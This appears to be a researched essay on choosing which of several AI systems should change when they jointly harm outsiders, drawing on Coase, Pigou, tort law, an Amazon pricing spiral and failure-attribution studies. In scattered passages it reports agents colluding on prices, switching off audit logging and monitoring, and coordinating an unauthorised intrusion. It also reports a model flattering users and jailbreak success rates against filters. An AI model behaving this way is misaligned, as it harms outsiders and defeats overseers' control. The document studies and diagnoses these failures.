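# Deciding Which AI System Should Change When Several Jointly Cause Harm to Others

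## The problem and the economic ideas behind it

When AI systems run by different companies act in the same place, such as a road network or a market, their combined effect can harm people who have nothing to do with any of them, even if each system would be harmless alone. Stopping the harm may require only one of the systems to change, and somebody then has to decide which one. Lawyers and economists argued about this kind of decision long before AI existed, in cases such as railways that set fire to the crops beside them and a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door.

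Suppose three route-planning AIs, A, B and C, send vehicles down the same residential street. Each has a different operator, meaning the company or person able to change the system, whether its developer or the business that deploys it. The street can handle 100 vehicles an hour, but A sends 50, B sends 45 and C sends 20, for a total of 115. When traffic exceeds 100, each of the 500 households loses the equivalent of $200 a month, or $100,000 a month in total. Any of the operators could take its vehicles off the street, but doing so would cost it money.

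| System | Vehicles per hour | Monthly cost of leaving | Traffic if it leaves | Ground for choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $30,000 | 65 | Cheapest to change |
| B | 45 | $45,000 | 70 | Most capable |
| C | 20 | $60,000 | 95 | Newest |

A and B were there first, and the street could handle the 95 vehicles an hour they sent between them. C's launch raised the total to 115, but withdrawing any one of the three systems would bring it back under 100. So three principles that each sound reasonable lead to three different answers about which system should change. C seems most at fault if we judge by what changed just before the trouble began, but it also sends the fewest vehicles and costs the most to move.

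Real traffic is messier, but there is some evidence for the mechanism. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. They assumed that each service looks for a good route for the individual driver and does not coordinate traffic as a whole, and they raised the share of drivers following the advice from none to all in steps of ten percentage points. In heavy traffic, when every driver followed the advice, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome. Carbon dioxide emissions fell when few drivers followed the advice, but the gain shrank or disappeared as more did, and in Rome several services pushed emissions above the level with no advice. TomTom's eco-routing,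 which weighs fuel against time, showed a similar trend. The main results put all the advised drivers on a single service, but runs that mixed services gave similar results. The study supports the idea that individually sensible routes concentrate traffic, but it does not show that they concentrate it on residential streets, because the simulated traffic gathered mostly on highways and main roads.

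### Externalities and interaction harms

Economists call the households' loss an externality, which is a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it and are not compensated. The idea extends easily to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that places orders for a manufacturer. One bad order can change a rival's revenue or, if the ordered part matters for safety, the risk to workers. Neither the rival nor the workers had any say in whether the agent could place orders.

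The households' loss is also an interaction harm, which is an externality that several systems cause together and none would cause alone. Here, no single system would cause the loss because fifty vehicles an hour would not bother anyone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses a broader category, multi-agent risks, which covers all safety hazards that emerge from agents' interaction, including some that are absent when the agents run separately. These hazards include leaks of private information between agents and agents working at cross-purposes, which may hurt the agents' own users, whereas interaction harms fall on outsiders.

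AI systems that each behave well can still cause harm together. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, point out that agents which would not spread misinformation alone can still form a cascade that amplifies a false belief. They also cite experiments in which agents built on language models learned to divide a simulated market between them and keep prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, make the general point that agents may be aligned individually, meaning that they act in accordance with human values, without being aligned as a group. They add that agents from different companies will interact without the shared norms, reputations and enforcement that restrain people. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February that evidence of such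 failures in deployed systems was still limited, while warning that the risk may grow as multi-agent systems spread.

### Pigou's answer

The standard remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. This idea goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou, whose *The Economics of Welfare* first appeared in 1920. When a business has to pay for the harm it causes, the harm becomes a business cost, and the business will cut it whenever that is cheaper than paying.

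Galiani's *AI at Your Side* illustrates the problem with a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Each steer sells for $300. The first costs $100 to raise, and each additional steer costs $50 more than the last, up to $300 for the fifth. Each steer also destroys $100 of crops. A rancher who ignores the crop damage keeps five steers. Including crop damage, the total cost is $350 for the fourth steer and $400 for the fifth, so those two together waste $150, and the best herd is three. A tax of $100 per steer makes the rancher pay for the crop damage, so the rancher stops at three without anyone dictating the size of the herd.

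This works because there is one rancher and each steer does its own separate damage. Neither is true on the street. If "the cause" means anything whose absence would have prevented the harm, then A, B and C each caused all of it. A tax set on that basis would charge each operator $100,000 a month, or $300,000 in total for $100,000 of harm. Each would then find leaving cheaper than paying, so the tax would press all three to fix the problem without identifying which one should. If all three left, they would spend $135,000 a month to save the households $100,000, when A could have done it alone for $30,000. And if they could foresee that the tax would end as soon as one of them left, each would have reason to stay and hope that another left first.

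### Coase's reply

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) criticized the Pigovian approach, which focused on restraining the party causing harm. He argued that harm of this sort is reciprocal, because protecting one party harms the other, and so "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm." For example, stopping cattle from straying onto a neighbor's land saves crops but reduces the supply of meat.

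The paper includes a case where the tax gives the wrong result even with a single polluter. A factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. A device that removes the smoke costs $90 a year, while the neighbours could avoid the damage, by moving or taking precautions, for $40. A $100 tax makes the factory buy the device. Society then spends $90 to avoid damage it could have avoided for $40, because the tax applied only to the factory, although the neighbours could also act. The same reasoning applies to the street. If the households could shield themselves for less than $60 a month each, that would cost less than even A's $30,000. The example assumes they cannot, so the choice is among the three systems.

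Coase's best-known illustration is a real dispute, *Sturges v Bridgman*, decided in 1879. Simpson (1996), a legal historian, recovered the details from the court records. Frederick Bridgman made confectionery in Wigmore Street, London, and pounded sugar and almonds in two mortars set against the back wall of his kitchen. One had stood there for fifty or sixty years, the other for twenty-six. Octavius Sturges, a doctor, moved into a house in adjoining Wimpole Street in 1865 and did not complain for eight years. In 1873 he built a consulting room at the end of his garden, against Bridgman's kitchen wall. He sued because the thumping kept him from concentrating and using his stethoscope, and the court ordered Bridgman to stop.

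Coase argued that the confectioner, Bridgman, and the doctor, Sturges, both caused the trouble, though most people would say that Bridgman's noise harmed Sturges. He reasoned that the mortars had disturbed no one until Sturges put his consulting room there. The economic question was whether using the machinery added more to Bridgman's income than it took from Sturges's, allowing for whatever either could do to adapt. For example, Sturges might have put up a second wall to deaden the noise, or Bridgman might have moved his mortars.

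Another of Coase's cases, *Bryant v Lefever*, is more like the street example because neither side was doing anything harmful in itself. In 1876 a man's neighbours rebuilt their house with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, after which his chimneys smoked whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded him £40, but the appeal judges reversed the verdict. One of them reasoned that the wall and timber were "harmless enough" and that the man caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires. Coase thought the judges had taken the wall as given. If they had taken the fires as given instead, the wall would have been the cause. Saying that C caused the harm on the street likewise means taking A's and B's 95 vehicles as given.

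Simpson doubted that Coase's economics needed to depart so far from the ordinary idea of causation. He noted that lawyers everywhere rely on that idea and do not treat harms and costs as equivalent. He added that once causation runs both ways, there is no end to the changes one would have to consider. His hardest case was the suggestion that women could prevent assaults on the streets at night by staying at home, which raises the question of whether that should settle the matter even if it were the cheapest precaution. Coase answered Simpson's criticisms, and Campbell and Klaes (2016), in *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?*, later revisited the debate, which they call neglected.

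The objection is strongest against proposals that the victims should give way, such as telling the 500 households to move. It is much weaker when the choice is among A, B and C, since all three put vehicles on the street and so contribute to the harm.

### The Coase theorem

If Sturges had a right to quiet but the mortars were worth more to Bridgman than the consulting room was to Sturges, Bridgman could have paid Sturges to put up with the noise. If the court had ruled the other way and quiet had been worth more, Sturges could have paid Bridgman to stop. Coase concluded that if making such deals cost nothing, the ruling would determine who paid whom but not whether the mortars kept running.

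That is the core of what the economist George Stigler later named the Coase theorem. Coase never formulated it exactly. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) states the usual version: if property rights are well defined and there are no transaction costs, rational parties will reach the best use of resources on their own. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. Property rights are well defined when the law gives one party a clear entitlement, either to go on as before or to demand that the other stop. The stronger claim, that the outcome is the same whoever starts with the entitlement, also requires that holding it not make people so much richer or poorer that they value things differently.

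If the households on the street are entitled to have traffic kept under 100, the operators must stop the harm or pay for it. The cheapest solution is for A to leave, and B and C would rather contribute to A's $30,000 cost than leave themselves. If the operators are instead entitled to use the street as they please, the households lose $100,000 a month, so they would gain by paying A between $30,000 and that amount to leave. A leaves in both cases, and the entitlement determines only who pays.

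People often associate Coase with this frictionless world, which annoyed him. In his paper, he called the assumption of costless deals "very unrealistic", and years later, in a passage that Galiani quotes, he described the frictionless world as one "which I was hoping to persuade economists to leave". He was interested in what happens when deals are expensive. In Galiani's rancher example, the size of the herd then depends on the law. A deal between the rancher and the farmer costs $200, but cutting the herd from five steers to three would save only $150. If the rancher owes the farmer for damaged crops, the herd still falls to three, because the rancher is paying $100 a steer with or without a deal. If the rancher owes nothing, only a deal could shrink the herd, and it would cost more than it saved, so the herd stays at five.

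The margin on the street is larger, since moving A saves $70,000 a month net. But if the operators hold the entitlement, the deal fails if it costs more than $140 a household to organise 500 households, settle who contributes what, and check that A's vehicles stay away. If the households held the entitlement, they would not have to buy A out, but the three operators, unlike the lone rancher, would still have to settle which of them leaves. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper about firms that automate jobs and so shrink one another's markets, notes that the standard applications of the theorem involve two parties or a handful, and that Coase himself acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down when the numbers are large. Even three operators face further obstacles, such as a hold-out, a party whose consent is needed and who delays or overcharges to gain a larger share.

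Coase saw government intervention as only one of several options when bargaining fails, and he insisted that each has its own costs. One firm could own all the conflicting activities and settle the matter by an internal order. For example, a company that ran A, B and C would move A. A regulator could issue rules, which he thought most likely to help where many people are affected, as with smoke. Or everyone could live with the harm, if the cost of ending it would exceed the benefit.

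### Who should change, who should pay and who is to blame

The word "responsible" covers all three of these questions, and people arguing about AI harms easily shift from one to another, even though the answers can differ.

Who should change depends on which changes would stop the harm in future and what each would cost. On cost alone, A should change in the street case because it is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest total cost to society.

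Who should pay is a question about how to divide the loss once the change has happened. A could leave and bear the whole $30,000, B and C could cover it because A's departure lets them stay, or the three could split it. The households could also pay, if the law gave them no right to complain. Traffic falls to 65 in every case. Coase remarked that the immediate question for courts is who has the legal right to do what, not what anyone will do. The parties may then trade those rights. The order against Bridgman gave Sturges the right to silence the mortars, and he remained free to sell that right.

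Blame depends on how people behaved, such as whether C's operator knew that the street was nearly full, or whether anyone had warned the other two. The figures for the street don't show this, and quite possibly nobody did anything wrong. Even if someone did, the harm can be hard to trace to them. In the purchasing case from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a harmful order has five joint causes: a vendor's web page, the retrieval step that let the page in, the model that followed it, the agent's authority to place orders, and a review cycle so slow that the order went out forty times before anyone looked. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on culpability in AI systems, considers agents that absorb strategies from thousands of others on a shared platform, and finds that the resulting harm may not trace back to any one person's choices. It would still examine the platform's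 operator, who chose to let the agents interact without moderation.

In the street example, most of the blame might belong to someone who runs none of the three systems, perhaps an official who ignored the traffic counts. Moving A would still cost the least, and the households would keep losing $100,000 a month until one of the three systems left.

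## Finding which changes would stop the harm

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics text. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reported that each seller's software set its price based on the other's. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the exact rules by watching the listings, and Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes his account. Once a day one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

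Each rule made sense on its own. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, profnath's rule kept its price just below the competition's. Eisen presumed that bordeebook did not have a copy and needed a margin to buy one elsewhere if someone ordered it. Together, though, the rules multiplied the price by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589) every day. At that rate, a $135 book costs more than $23 million after 51 days.

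If profnath's factor is *p* and bordeebook's is *b*, the price after *n* rounds is the starting price times (*pb*)ⁿ. The price climbs only while *pb* is above 1, so either seller could have stopped the rise alone. Bordeebook could have cut its factor to 1.0017, or profnath could have cut its factor to 0.787, which means pricing about 21% below bordeebook.

In the actual case, the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Eisen reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that profnath's price dropped to $106.23 the next day and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Profnath's drop was enough to bring both prices down, but keeping them down required a change to one of the pricing rules. If both rules had kept running unchanged, the price would have returned to its peak before mid-June.

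Asking which changes would end the harm is more useful than asking who caused it, because the first question has a definite answer even when the second does not. In the price spiral, both sellers' rules were necessary, so each seller could truthfully say that the price would have stayed reasonable without the other. The three operators on the residential street could say the same about one another.

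### Minimal repair sets

A minimal repair set is a group of changes that together stop the harm, when no smaller part of the group would. The street example has three minimal repair sets: A leaves, B leaves, or C leaves. The harm would also stop if A and B both left, but that pair is not minimal because either departure is enough.

A minimal set contains no unnecessary changes, but it need not be the smallest or least disruptive set. Suppose profnath would lower its multiplier to 0.90 and bordeebook would lower its own to 1.11. Profnath's change alone leaves a product of 1.14 and bordeebook's alone leaves 1.11, so the price keeps rising either way. Together they bring the product to 0.999, which stops the rise. The pair is therefore a minimal repair set, as is the larger change that either seller could make alone. The answer depends on which changes the investigator considers, and one who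 considers only switching systems off will miss the milder ones.

The list can also include changes to the environment where the systems interact. Amazon, for example, could have capped the price of a paperback. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a fix of this kind in a simulated company. Five customer-service agents could each pay compensation up to their own limit, and a shared cap applied to each customer's total. The agents' combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The researchers then had a repair agent rewrite the workflow's controls without changing the models behind the service agents, and every total stayed within the cap in 20 new runs. One company owned that whole workflow, but when the systems belong to different operators, someone with authority over all of them has to impose the control.

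### Testing changes by replay

In the street example, subtraction is enough to find the minimal repair sets. Finding them is harder when agents exchange messages, and the most direct way to test a change is to rerun the episode with it. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that does this systematically and returns every minimal repair set of one or two messages. The full collection is called the minimal repair family.

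In their trial with a real language model, a planner agent divides an arithmetic problem between two solvers, and each solver sends a number to an aggregator, which produces the answer. The researchers corrupt the number from one or both solvers so that the run fails.

The procedure begins with a dependency graph, which has a point for every message and an arrow from each message to any later one that depends on it. It follows the arrows backwards from the failure and discards every message that could not have affected the result, such as an audit note that no agent used. It then lists the candidates for repair. Each candidate is either a single remaining message or a pair of remaining messages from different agents, where neither message affects the other but both affect the same later step.

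The procedure then replaces one message with its correct version, reruns everything downstream and checks the answer. The researchers ran each trial three times and accepted a change as a repair if at least two runs succeeded. If correcting a single message passes this test, that message is a minimal repair set, and the procedure can skip any pair containing it because the second correction would be unnecessary. It tests the remaining pairs last. A pair is a minimal repair set if correcting both messages works and correcting either one alone does not.

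Testing each of *n* messages alone and in every pair takes 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 trials, including one with no change to confirm that the run still fails. Two solvers' messages and an audit note therefore require seven trials, or 21 calls to the model at three runs per trial. Discarding the audit note leaves three trials (nine calls) when one correction is enough, and four trials (12 calls) when both messages need correcting. The researchers ran 24 such cases, split equally among faults in one message, faults that required both corrections, and faults that either correction would fix. The procedure found the complete family every time, using an average of 10 calls.

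It was also right in all 90 simulated workflows of the same three kinds, each with 6 to 14 candidate messages. On these, it needed an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for an exhaustive search.

Three of the other methods that Li and colleagues tested failed in some cases. Replaying the log with one message corrected at a time never found the right answer when two messages both needed correcting, because each trial still ended in failure and so neither message was identified as a cause. A language model that read the log without replaying anything also missed all of these joint faults. Another method ranked messages by their average contribution to the result and reported the top two. It found the joint faults, but it also reported two messages when correcting either one would have been enough.

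These tests are small and artificial. The researchers planted the faults and supplied the correct version of each message, which someone would have to work out after a real failure. The procedure also doesn't test combinations larger than pairs, and it returned nothing in 30 further cases where one faulty message fed into another.

The most important result for separate companies is that hiding a random 10% of the graph's arrows reduced the share of cases in which the procedure recovered the exact family from 1.000 to 0.552. A missing arrow can make a relevant message look irrelevant, so the procedure never tests it. With separate companies, the missing arrows would not be random, because each operator can see inside its own system. The arrows most likely to be missing are those between companies, which are the ones an interaction harm runs through.

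### Alternative care and joint care

Accident law makes a similar distinction. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) separates alternative care, where a precaution by any one party is enough, from joint care, where several parties must take precautions together. (A tortfeasor is someone who commits a civil wrong.) *Tortfest* (Dillbary, 2013) gives the example of a restaurant fire that would do $100 of damage to a customer. The gas supplier could prevent it with a $60 detector, or the restaurant's owner could prevent it with a $70 extinguisher, so buying both would waste money.

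Dillbary also describes four landowners who let a chemical leak into a river. Three leaks are enough to contaminate the water, but two are not. If all four landowners are leaking, stopping one leak does not prevent the contamination, but stopping any two does. There are therefore six minimal repair sets, each a pair of landowners. Li and colleagues' faults that either correction would fix are cases of alternative care, and their joint faults are cases of joint care.

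The original street is a case of alternative care, but different traffic figures would make it a case of joint care. Suppose A sends 60 vehicles an hour, B sends 55 and C sends 20, a total of 135, and the street can handle only 70. The costs of leaving and the households' loss of $100,000 a month stay the same.

| Who leaves | Vehicles per hour remaining | Monthly cost | Does the harm stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
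| A | 75 | $30,000 | No |
| B | 80 | $45,000 | No |
| C | 115 | $60,000 | No |
| A and B | 20 | $75,000 | Yes |
| A and C | 55 | $90,000 | Yes |
| B and C | 60 | $105,000 | Yes |

Each system would still be harmless alone, but now at least two must leave to stop the harm. The cheapest pair to remove is A and B, at $75,000. Removing B and C would also work, but it would cost $5,000 more than the harm it prevented. The answer again depends on which changes are possible. If B could reduce its traffic instead of leaving, A could leave and B could give up just five vehicles an hour, which would bring the total to exactly 70.

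In this version, no single operator's withdrawal would have prevented the harm, so the usual test of causation identifies nobody as a cause. This is the opposite failure from the original example, where the test identified all three operators because any one's withdrawal would have prevented the harm. Each operator can now truthfully say that the street would have been jammed even if it had withdrawn. Dillbary notes that courts may still treat each polluter as a cause in cases like this. An operator who left for a week, saw no improvement and came back would have drawn the same wrong conclusion that the single-message replays suggested. Testing withdrawals separately would clear A, B and C, even though the households would keep losing money.

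When several parties must all take care to prevent a harm, their combined precautions can also cost more than the harm itself. Dillbary imagines campers above a $90 cabin. Any one camper's fire could burn it down, and each camper would have to spend $40 on precautions. If there are two campers, they should spend the $80 to protect the cabin. With three, the precautions would cost $120, which is more than the cabin is worth, so it is cheaper to let it burn and compensate the owner.

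### When the obvious fix fails

The number of causes needed to produce a harm is easy to confuse with the number that must be removed to stop it. If an agent breaks a rule only after receiving two messages, removing either one prevents the violation. A harm like this, which requires several causes together, calls for alternative care. If either message alone would have been enough, both have to be removed, so a harm with interchangeable causes calls for joint care.

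Removing a single message may not stop the harm when other messages can play the same role. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) tested this by placing messages that supported a forbidden action, such as turning off monitoring, in conversations between agents. With three interchangeable messages, the deciding agent still broke the rule 99% of the time after the one that seemed most necessary was deleted. Deleting the group of messages selected by Chidichimo's method cut this to 10%. With two interchangeable messages, the figures were 81% and 7%.

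This pattern also appeared when nobody had planted the messages. In a simulated software deployment, agents wrote to one another freely, and some then broke the rules by switching off audit logging. Of the 485 violations that Chidichimo could analyse, 61% depended on interchangeable messages, 17% on a mixture, such as one message combined with either of two others, and only 5% on messages that all had to be present. If deployed systems behave similarly, removing one bad influence at a time will often look useless. However, the figures come from one kind of task, and the study deleted messages, whereas an operator would more often have to change a whole agent.

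Removing the cause can also fail because it comes too late. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents running on the same language model. One agent at a time saw the others' opinions and chose between two positions. The agents tended to follow the majority but also had a leaning of their own, and the chance that an agent chose the first position closely followed the formula

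P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

Here *m* is the balance of opinion, from −1 when every agent holds the second position to 1 when every agent holds the first. The strength of conformity is β, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards the first position. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, the agents lean slightly towards the first position. But if 95% of the group holds the second, *m* is −0.9 and the formula gives an agent only a 4% chance of choosing the first, so the majority persists.

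The researchers then added agents that never changed their position, and later withdrew them. On one question, adding 35 of these agents changed the group's view, and the change lasted after the researchers withdrew them. On a question about renewable energy, where the model's own leaning was strong enough to overcome conformity, the group returned to its original view after the withdrawal, even when the researchers had added 225.

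In the group that stayed tipped, the stubborn agents caused the shift, but withdrawing them without resetting the group's opinions did not undo it. In the Amazon case, by contrast, resetting the book's price would have worked for a few weeks even without changing a rule. An investigator therefore has to test a change from the systems' current state. Rerunning the episode from the beginning without the stubborn agents would show no shift, and would wrongly suggest that withdrawing them today would undo it. These were opinion experiments with no outsiders to harm, but similar persistence could arise wherever agents base their behavior on what other agents are already doing.

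Changing more of the agents can make the harm worse. This cannot happen on the street, where each departure can only reduce traffic, but *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) found it in simulated groups of ten agents living under an increasingly coercive authority. Fukui instructed a varying share of each group to refuse harmful acts and protect the vulnerable, then scored the group's behaviour. The score, where lower is better, rose with sexual content and private monologue and fell with protective speech. A larger share of instructed agents lowered the score by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. Across 16 languages, behaviour improved as expected in eight and stayed the same or got worse in the other eight.

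This evidence is weaker than that from the other two experiments. Fukui changed the agents' instructions rather than their training, wrote those instructions in English regardless of the language the agents used, and measured behaviour by counting keywords. The Japanese reversal also depended on the model. Still, the result is a reason to test a whole set of changes together before asking several operators to make them.

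A repair that stops one harm can leave or create others. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning system that combined $2,880 of lodging with $720 of transport. Each booking was valid on its own, but together they exceeded the family's $3,000 budget. Cheaper lodging would fix the budget but might not hold the whole family. When Ma and colleagues retested their repaired workflows for five risks, including the compensation cap, the original failures recurred in 3 of 100 runs. Fresh audits of those runs produced 30 further findings, although some of the problems may have predated the repairs.

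Deletions can also disrupt correct decisions. Chidichimo applied the same method to recorded games of *Among Us*, in which players try to identify hidden impostors. Removing the information behind correct votes cut votes against the original impostor from 92% to 54%. The method finds what supports a decision, but a person still has to judge whether that decision should be stopped.

### What automated tools can do, and the logs they need

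Researchers are trying to automate this investigation, a task they call failure attribution. A program reads the record of a failed run and names the agent and the step at fault. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs. Its own method, which checks how each agent used the information it received, did best. Averaged over five sets of runs, it named the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may speak many times, so a program can pick the wrong occasion and still name the right agent.

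The averages combine very different results. On runs of a multi-agent system called Magentic-One in which researchers had inserted the error, the method found the right step 80.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 31.0% on a hand-crafted set of tasks with naturally occurring failures from the same kind of system. The tasks also differed, but the gap suggests that planted errors are easier to find than real ones. This is a reason to be cautious about the perfect scores in Li and colleagues' experiments, which also used planted errors.

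The benchmarks count an error as decisive if correcting it alone would have turned failure into success, and if several errors qualify, the right answer is the earliest. A better score would therefore not settle which system should change. In a case of alternative care, this rule selects the earliest possible fix, though a later one may be less burdensome. In a case of joint care, no error counts as decisive, since no single correction would help. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a newer benchmark have several acceptable answers. This is closer to what is needed here, but a list of acceptable answers still does not show which systems have to change together.

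Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a log has a further weakness, because investigators cannot tell from a transcript what caused a failure and what merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to a saved point, change only the suspected cause and let the system continue.

The researchers' own test shows how easily a replay can differ from the original run. They took snapshots of 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the stream of random numbers that determined when a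 tool failed. Once the researchers saved that position as well, every replay matched the original. The test did not involve a language model, so it does not show how much such errors would change a model's behaviour. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers, in which case investigators would have to compare many repeated runs.

These results give a fairly good idea of what companies would have to record. Each message or action needs a time and an identifier that both the sender and the receiver keep, so that their logs can be joined. The logs also need to show which earlier information each action used, since those links make up the dependency graph. Replay requires a record of each model's version and instructions, the results its tools returned and the state of any random process. It also requires the other operators' cooperation, because no company can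 rerun another company's system to see how it would have responded to a different message.

Even when records exist, their volume can be a problem. Chidichimo describes an incident during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, in which agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators identified about 1,200 communicating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had difficulty reconstructing which agents had done what.

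Some harms can be diagnosed with far less information. Eisen diagnosed the bookselling bots from public prices, without seeing either seller's code. On the street, hourly vehicle counts from A, B and C would be enough to find every minimal repair set, if all three used the same clock and the same definition of the street. But each operator's own log would show only its own vehicles, perhaps 50 an hour on a street with room for 100. The operator would see nothing to fix and would have little reason to share the log with competitors, which is part of the case for requiring such logs by law.

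## Choosing the system that is cheapest to change

Counting vehicles can show that removing A, B or C would clear the street, but not which of them should go. The standard answer in the economics of accidents is to pick the change that costs society least. Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, made the case for this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimize the total of what people spend on precautions and the harm that still happens. Because precautions cost money too, he thought the law should not try to prevent every accident.

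As Ben-Shahar explains in *Causation and Forseeability* (1997), Calabresi would treat the least-cost avoider as the legal cause of an accident if prevention costs less than the harm. Courts normally ask who caused a harm before deciding who is liable. Calabresi would have them compare costs first and name the cause based only on the result.

The economist Harold Demsetz explained in *When Does the Rule of Liability Matter?* (1972) when it makes a practical difference which party the law requires to avoid a harm. The parties can correct a court that picks the wrong one if bargaining is cheap, but if it is expensive the mistake stands, so the law should put the duty on whoever can avoid the harm at lower cost.

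The rule fits in one line:

T(*S*) = C(*S*) + H(*S*)

Here *S* is either a minimal repair set or the option of doing nothing, C is the cost of making the changes, and H is the harm that remains. The best choice is the *S* with the lowest total T. On the original street, H is zero if any system leaves and $100,000 a month if none does, so the rule picks system A, the cheapest to move. In the busier version, where two systems had to go, it picks systems A and B. If A could not leave in that version, the rule would pick doing nothing, because removing systems B and C costs more than the harm.

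A change should get credit only for harm it can prevent. Ben-Shahar gives the example of *City of Piqua v. Morris* (1918), in which the defendant had taken too few precautions against flooding, but the flood that came would have overwhelmed proper precautions as well. Whether flood defences are worth their price depends only on the moderate floods, which they can hold back. Similarly, if football crowds jam the street on some Saturdays whatever the operators do, the households' losses on those days are no reason to move A.

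Critics object that causation serves purposes other than efficiency, and the objection has some force in the street example. A may be cheap to move because its operator took the trouble to build an adjustable system. If the operator also has to pay for the move, it would have done better to build a rigid one. The rule is easier to defend if it settles only which system changes and leaves open who pays.

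### When several parties should act

In cases of joint care, the question is how much care each party should take. Ben-Shahar traces the standard model to Brown (1973), who made expected harm, H, depend on the care both parties take. If one party spends *x* on care and the other spends *y*, the aim is to minimise *x* + *y* + H(*x*, *y*).

Suppose the last dollar the first party spends prevents $3 of harm, while the second party's last dollar prevents $1. Moving a dollar of spending from the second party to the first would prevent another $2 or so of harm at no extra cost. Shifts like this keep reducing total harm until the last dollar from each party prevents the same amount. Neither party should keep spending once another dollar would prevent less than $1 of harm.

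On a different street, the operator with lower costs should do more of the work, but not all of it. The street has 20 too many vehicles an hour, and each costs residents $1,000 a month. One operator can divert its first vehicle for $100, its second for $200 and so on. A second operator's costs rise in steps of $200. The first should divert ten vehicles and the second five, because the next vehicle would cost either of them more than the $1,000 it saved. Together they spend $8,500 and leave $5,000 of harm, for a total of $13,500. If only the first operator acted, it should still stop at ten vehicles, and the total would be $15,500.

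This reasoning works only if the parties can adjust their precautions a little at a time. If the only precaution available to each system is to leave entirely, there is no last dollar of spending to compare, and the choice again depends on comparing totals.

### What a change costs

The example so far has taken A's $30,000 cost as given. In practice, the cost of changing an AI system has several parts, and people other than its operator bear some of them.

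The cost of changing a system includes engineering and testing, which are mostly one-off costs and so have to be spread over the months that the change lasts. It also includes lost usefulness, such as longer trips for A's customers. Lost revenue is a poor measure of lost usefulness, because if A's customers switch to B and get equally good routes, A's operator loses money but society loses very little. A change may also cause new failures, for example by sending A's vehicles down another street that a fourth system's vehicles already fill. The operator may have to repeat the work whenever it updates the model, because a new version may not behave like the old one.

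If a change has a one-off cost of E and lasts *n* months, its monthly cost is E/*n* + U + F, where U is the monthly cost of lost usefulness and F is the expected monthly cost of new failures. Suppose that for A, E is $60,000, U is $15,000 and F is $5,000. If the change lasts six months, A's monthly cost is $30,000. If A's operator updates its model every two months and has to redo the work each time, A's monthly cost rises to $50,000 even with the same traffic, and B becomes the cheapest system to change at $45,000 a month.

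An outsider would struggle to fill in these numbers, and operators may hide or inflate them.

### Fast fixes and reliable fixes

An operator can rewrite the system's instructions, filter its outputs, fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples), retrain it from an earlier stage, change the rules for what it exchanges with other systems, or withdraw it. These options differ greatly in speed and reliability.

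OpenAI used two of these methods in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Late on 27 April it changed the model's instructions, which reduced the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the instructions was quicker, but OpenAI still thought it necessary to withdraw the update. Withdrawal was easy because an acceptable older version was ready to take over. Instructions can also cause harm quickly. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI blamed instructions that had been active for 16 hours.

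Filters can work well, but they have running costs. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters that screened a model's inputs and outputs for help with weapons such as biological agents. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and the model's computing costs by 23.7%.

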